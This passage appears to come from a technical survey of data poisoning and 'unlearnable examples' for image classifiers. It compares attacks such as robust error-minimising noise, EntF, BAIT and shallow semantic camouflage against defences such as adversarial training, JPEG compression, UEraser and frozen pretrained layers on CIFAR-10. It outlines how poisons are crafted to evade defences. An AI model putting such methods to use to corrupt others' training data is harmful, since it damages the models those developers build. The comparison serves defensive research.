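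Robust noise with $\rho_u=8/255$ and $\rho_a=4/255$ lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy to 30.69% under adversarial training at 2/255 and to 48.16% at 4/255. With the other three attacks, the ResNet-18's accuracy was between 88.02% and 88.96% at 4/255. The robust noise also lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50 to 40.65% and a wide ResNet to 48.39% at 4/255, but it lowered a DenseNet-121's accuracy only from 83.27% on clean data to 81.48%.

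The noise also depends on the attacker preparing for data augmentation, which Fu and colleagues did by averaging the loss over random transformations of each image. Without this averaging, the victim trained at 4/255 scored 89.41%, almost the same as with clean data. Adversarial poisons depend much less on such preparation, at least when the victim trains in the ordinary way.

When protected and clean images were mixed, the robust noise protected the images only against mild adversarial training. With 80% of the data poisoned and a defence budget of 2/255, the victim scored 82.98%, slightly below the 83.37% it reached when trained on the clean images alone. At 4/255 it scored 88.09%, compared with 79.41% on the clean images alone, so it had learned much from the protected ones.

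Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023) proved in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* that if noise of size $\epsilon$ can make a dataset linearly separable, noise of size $\eta+\epsilon$ can make it stay separable under any further change of up to $\eta$. An attacker therefore needs a budget that exceeds the defender's by enough to make the data separable. This explains another group's report that an attack with a budget of 16/255 defeated adversarial training at 8/255.

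A second theorem states that an attacker with four times the defender's budget can always create such noise, but only if the number of pixel values $d$ is large enough:

$$e^{-d\epsilon^2/8}+e^{-d/50}\le\frac{1}{2NC}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the defender's budget, $N$ the number of images and $C$ the number of classes. Zhu and colleagues apply the result to CIFAR-10 with a defence budget of 2/255 and an attack budget of 8/255. But CIFAR-10 has 3,072 pixel values per image, 50,000 images and ten classes, so the condition holds only for defence budgets above about 48/255. The attacker would then need a budget of about 193/255, three quarters of a pixel's full range. The theorem therefore does not cover attacks at the usual budget.

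Their experiments do support the general pattern. Against error-minimising noise bounded at 8/255, adversarial training without data augmentation gave 10.13% accuracy with a training radius of 2/255, 69.92% with 4/255 and 76.53% with 6/255. Accuracy then fell to 61.70% with 16/255, as the harm from adversarial training outweighed the benefit. Fu and colleagues had measured 71.43% with 2/255 and augmentation, so the two defences seem to work better together.

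Wen and colleagues (2023) questioned whether adversarial training is a "silver bullet" against poisoning and designed an attack, EntF, for victims who use it. EntF is meant to make the features of different classes overlap. When Zhu and colleagues tested it, adversarially trained victims scored 73.61%, about ten points less than with most other poisons. But victims scored 83.10% with ordinary training and 90.84% with strong data augmentation. EntF therefore works mainly against victims who choose adversarial training, which takes more compute, and an attacker would have to predict that choice.

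### Cheaper defences

Several methods are designed to remove the perturbations, or their effect, without the drawbacks of adversarial training. Zhu and colleagues compared some of them on CIFAR-10. One of the poisons they tested, which they call "Err-max", appears to be Fowl and colleagues' class-targeted attack, since a model trained on it without a defense had 7.19% accuracy, almost the same as in the original paper.

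| Defence | Err-max (adversarial) | Error-minimising | Robust error-minimising | Autoregressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.19% | 10.09% | 25.30% | 17.18% |
| Adversarial training | 84.75% | 84.00% | 81.06% | 85.25% |
| Compression or greyscale | 84.36% | 85.24% | 83.84% | 85.11% |
| UEraser | 47.46% | 86.37% | 78.39% | 87.21% |
| Strong augmentation | 56.96% | 75.62% | 79.21% | 75.81% |
| Strong augmentation with adversarial noise | 61.19% | 88.01% | 79.28% | 80.20% |

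The compression and greyscale method comes from Liu, Zhao and Larson (2023). Converting an image to greyscale removes patterns found only in the differences between colour channels. JPEG compression divides an image into small blocks and discards much of the fine detail in each. Adversarial perturbations consist largely of fine detail, so compression is probably what works against them. This simple processing did as well as adversarial training against the Err-max poisons.

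Heavy compression also removes useful detail. Li and colleagues found that a pretrained ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell from 84.10% without compression to 82.64% at JPEG quality 90 and 73.95% at quality 10. A victim who knew how much compression was needed to undo the poison could avoid some of this loss, but would need clean test images to find out.

UEraser, which Qin and colleagues proposed in 2023, applies combinations of augmentations and trains on versions of the image with a high loss. It resembles adversarial training, but it looks for the worst case among ordinary image transformations instead of among all small changes to the pixels. It defeated error-minimising and autoregressive noise but raised accuracy on the Err-max poisons only to 47.46%.

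Zhu and colleagues' own defence uses random resized crops, flips, colour changes and greyscale conversion. They also adversarially train a two-layer network, use it to generate one fixed perturbation for each image, and add these perturbations before training the main network. The aim is to destroy patterns that simple networks can learn. The small network generates the perturbations more than three times faster than a ResNet-18 would. On the Err-max poisons, the perturbations alone raised accuracy to 28.74%, and the full method raised it to 61.19%, its lowest score among the four poisons in the table. Zhu and colleagues leave better defences against these poisons to future work.

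Defences that disrupt simple patterns are less effective against adversarial poisons than against error-minimising noise. This fits the evidence that adversarial poisons contain features of real classes. An augmentation that keeps a real frog recognisable to the network may also preserve some of the frog features that an attacker has added to an image of a cat. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used orthogonal projection to remove linear patterns from poisoned images, but it barely helped against class-targeted adversarial poisons.

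Other defences rebuild each image with a generative model, and *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. D-VAE uses a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it. It limits how much information the code can hold, which separates the perturbation from the rest of the image. AVATAR uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn noisy images into natural ones. It adds noise to drown out the perturbation and then removes the noise. Wang and colleagues report that both can restore images well but require complex models and a lot of additional data. If that data has to resemble the protected images, a victim who has enough of it may not need the protected images.

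### Victims that start from a pretrained network

Many developers fine-tune a network already trained on a large dataset such as ImageNet, which means they continue its training on their own data. This can weaken a poison even if the developer is not trying to defend against one.

The table below gives the accuracy of CIFAR-10 victims in experiments by Li and colleagues. For the last two columns, they fine-tuned all the weights of networks pretrained on ImageNet. BAIT is their own attack, and game unlearnable examples come from a 2024 method that treats poisoning as a game between attacker and victim.

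| Poison | ResNet-18 from scratch | Pretrained ResNet-18 | Pretrained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.10% | 86.48% |
| Error-minimising | 16.42% | 61.82% | 57.54% |
| Robust error-minimising | 15.18% | 74.46% | 85.06% |
| Synthetic separable noise | 13.54% | 54.20% | 65.00% |
| Game unlearnable examples | 13.25% | 23.17% | 71.42% |
| BAIT | 10.18% | 14.40% | 14.82% |

Robust error-minimising noise had almost no effect on the pretrained ResNet-50, although it was designed to withstand adversarial training. The pretrained network already has features that predict the label from the visible content, so it can lower its loss while relying less on the noise.

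The benefit of pretraining depends on what the network learned from it. When Li and colleagues pretrained on CIFAR-100, whose images resemble those of CIFAR-10, a victim then trained on CIFAR-10 with error-minimising noise scored 48.58%. Pretraining on photographs of street numbers gave 28.33%. Some larger vision transformers, a newer type of network, resisted the poisons better than the ResNets.

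The fine-tuning settings may also matter. Li and colleagues used a low learning rate, and their pretrained ResNet-18 reached only 84.10% on clean data, about ten points below what networks trained from scratch usually reach. Small weight updates help a network keep its pretrained features, which would protect it against poisons but also limit how well it adapts to clean images.

Wang and colleagues went further and froze parts of the pretrained network. A ResNet-18 has four main groups of layers. The early groups detect simple patterns such as edges and textures, and the later ones combine them.

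| Poison on CIFAR-10 | Trained from scratch | First two groups frozen | Last two groups frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.40% | 90.54% | 93.42% |
| Error-minimising | 18.47% | 64.93% | 43.15% |
| Robust error-minimising | 17.25% | 45.76% | 24.83% |
| NTGA | 11.83% | 67.12% | 14.57% |
| Autoregressive | 13.91% | 79.27% | 12.41% |

Freezing the early layers weakened every poison and lowered accuracy on clean data by less than three points. Wang and colleagues suggest that these layers filter out the noise because they learned to respond to natural images. The results for autoregressive noise fit this explanation well. A convolutional network can detect such noise with small filters in its early layers, but only if those layers can still change.

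Neither comparison includes class-targeted adversarial poisons, and the filtering explanation may not apply to them. Their perturbations contain features that networks trained on natural images already use, so frozen layers might pass those features on. But a pretrained network also has good features for the visible content, which could outweigh the added ones. Fine-tuning the same pretrained networks on Fowl and colleagues' poisons could show which effect is stronger.

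In 2021, Tao and colleagues also tested rotation-based self-supervised learning. In this method, a network first learns to predict how far each image has been rotated, which requires no class labels. A simple classifier then learns the real classes from the network's features. Tao and colleagues adapted their attacks to the rotation task and found that the network learned poor features, even though the final classifier was trained on clean data. Adversarial training improved the features substantially for every attack.

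### Perturbations made for pretrained victims

The attacker could respond by using a pretrained crafting model. Li and colleagues tried this with existing attacks, but a pretrained ResNet-18 victim still kept most of its accuracy. Pretraining the crafting model lowered the victim's accuracy from 61.82% to 59.84% for error-minimising noise, and from 74.46% to 56.08% for the robust version of that noise.

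BAIT also changes the objective. Let $\delta^j$ be a perturbation shared by all images of class $j$, and let $x^i$ be an image from another class $i$. The attacker solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(F(x^i+\delta^j;\theta),\,j\big)\big]\quad\text{with }\theta\text{ trained on }(x^i+\delta^i,\,i)$$

The perturbation for class $j$ must make the network assign label $j$ to images of other classes. If the perturbation can override the content of those images, the network should also rely on it in images that do belong to class $j$. The attacker approximates the effect of training with one step, then alternates between updating the perturbations and the crafting model. The attacker optimises the perturbations jointly because they all influence the same model.

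The released images of class $j$ contain a pattern that indicates their own label. This makes BAIT closer to a shortcut than to adversarial poisoning, which adds features of a wrong class. Tao and colleagues had already used a fixed model to fit shared perturbations towards the correct class. A victim model trained from scratch on the perturbed data reached only 13.58% accuracy. Repeating that attack with a pretrained crafting model would show how much BAIT gains from joint optimisation.

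The choice of wrong labels during the attack also matters. BAIT starts with the class the model is most likely to confuse with the true one, then moves to random classes and finally to the least similar class. With the first stage alone, the victim scored 23.68%. Adding the second stage lowered this to 20.60%, and adding the third lowered it to 14.40%.

Li and colleagues tested BAIT against a pretrained ResNet-18 that used common augmentations. Its accuracy was 13.69% with cutout, 14.58% with CutMix and 21.08% with mixup. JPEG compression had little effect until it became severe. Accuracy was 15.91% at quality 90 and 27.48% at quality 20, but 68.08% at quality 10. Li and colleagues point out that quality 10 visibly damages the images, but accuracy at that setting was only about six points lower than for a network trained on equally compressed clean images. Anyone willing to accept the loss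 of detail could therefore defeat most of the protection.

BAIT's perturbations stay within 8/255, so Theorem 1 applies to them as well. If a victim fine-tuned a pretrained network with adversarial training at that limit, the network's adversarial risk on the poisoned images would still be an upper bound on its clean risk.

Wang and colleagues designed their own perturbations to get past frozen early layers. They found that noise made with one set of pretrained weights can work against a victim that uses the same weights, but transfers poorly to other weights. Their method, shallow semantic camouflage, uses a reference network to keep the perturbed image's early features close to those of natural images. This prevents the early layers from filtering out the perturbation, which then has to act in the later layers. They report that the method outperforms earlier ones on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100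 and Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, including when the victim freezes its early layers. They also tested it on networks pretrained to focus on the content of images, a kind of pretraining that weakened the older poisons further.
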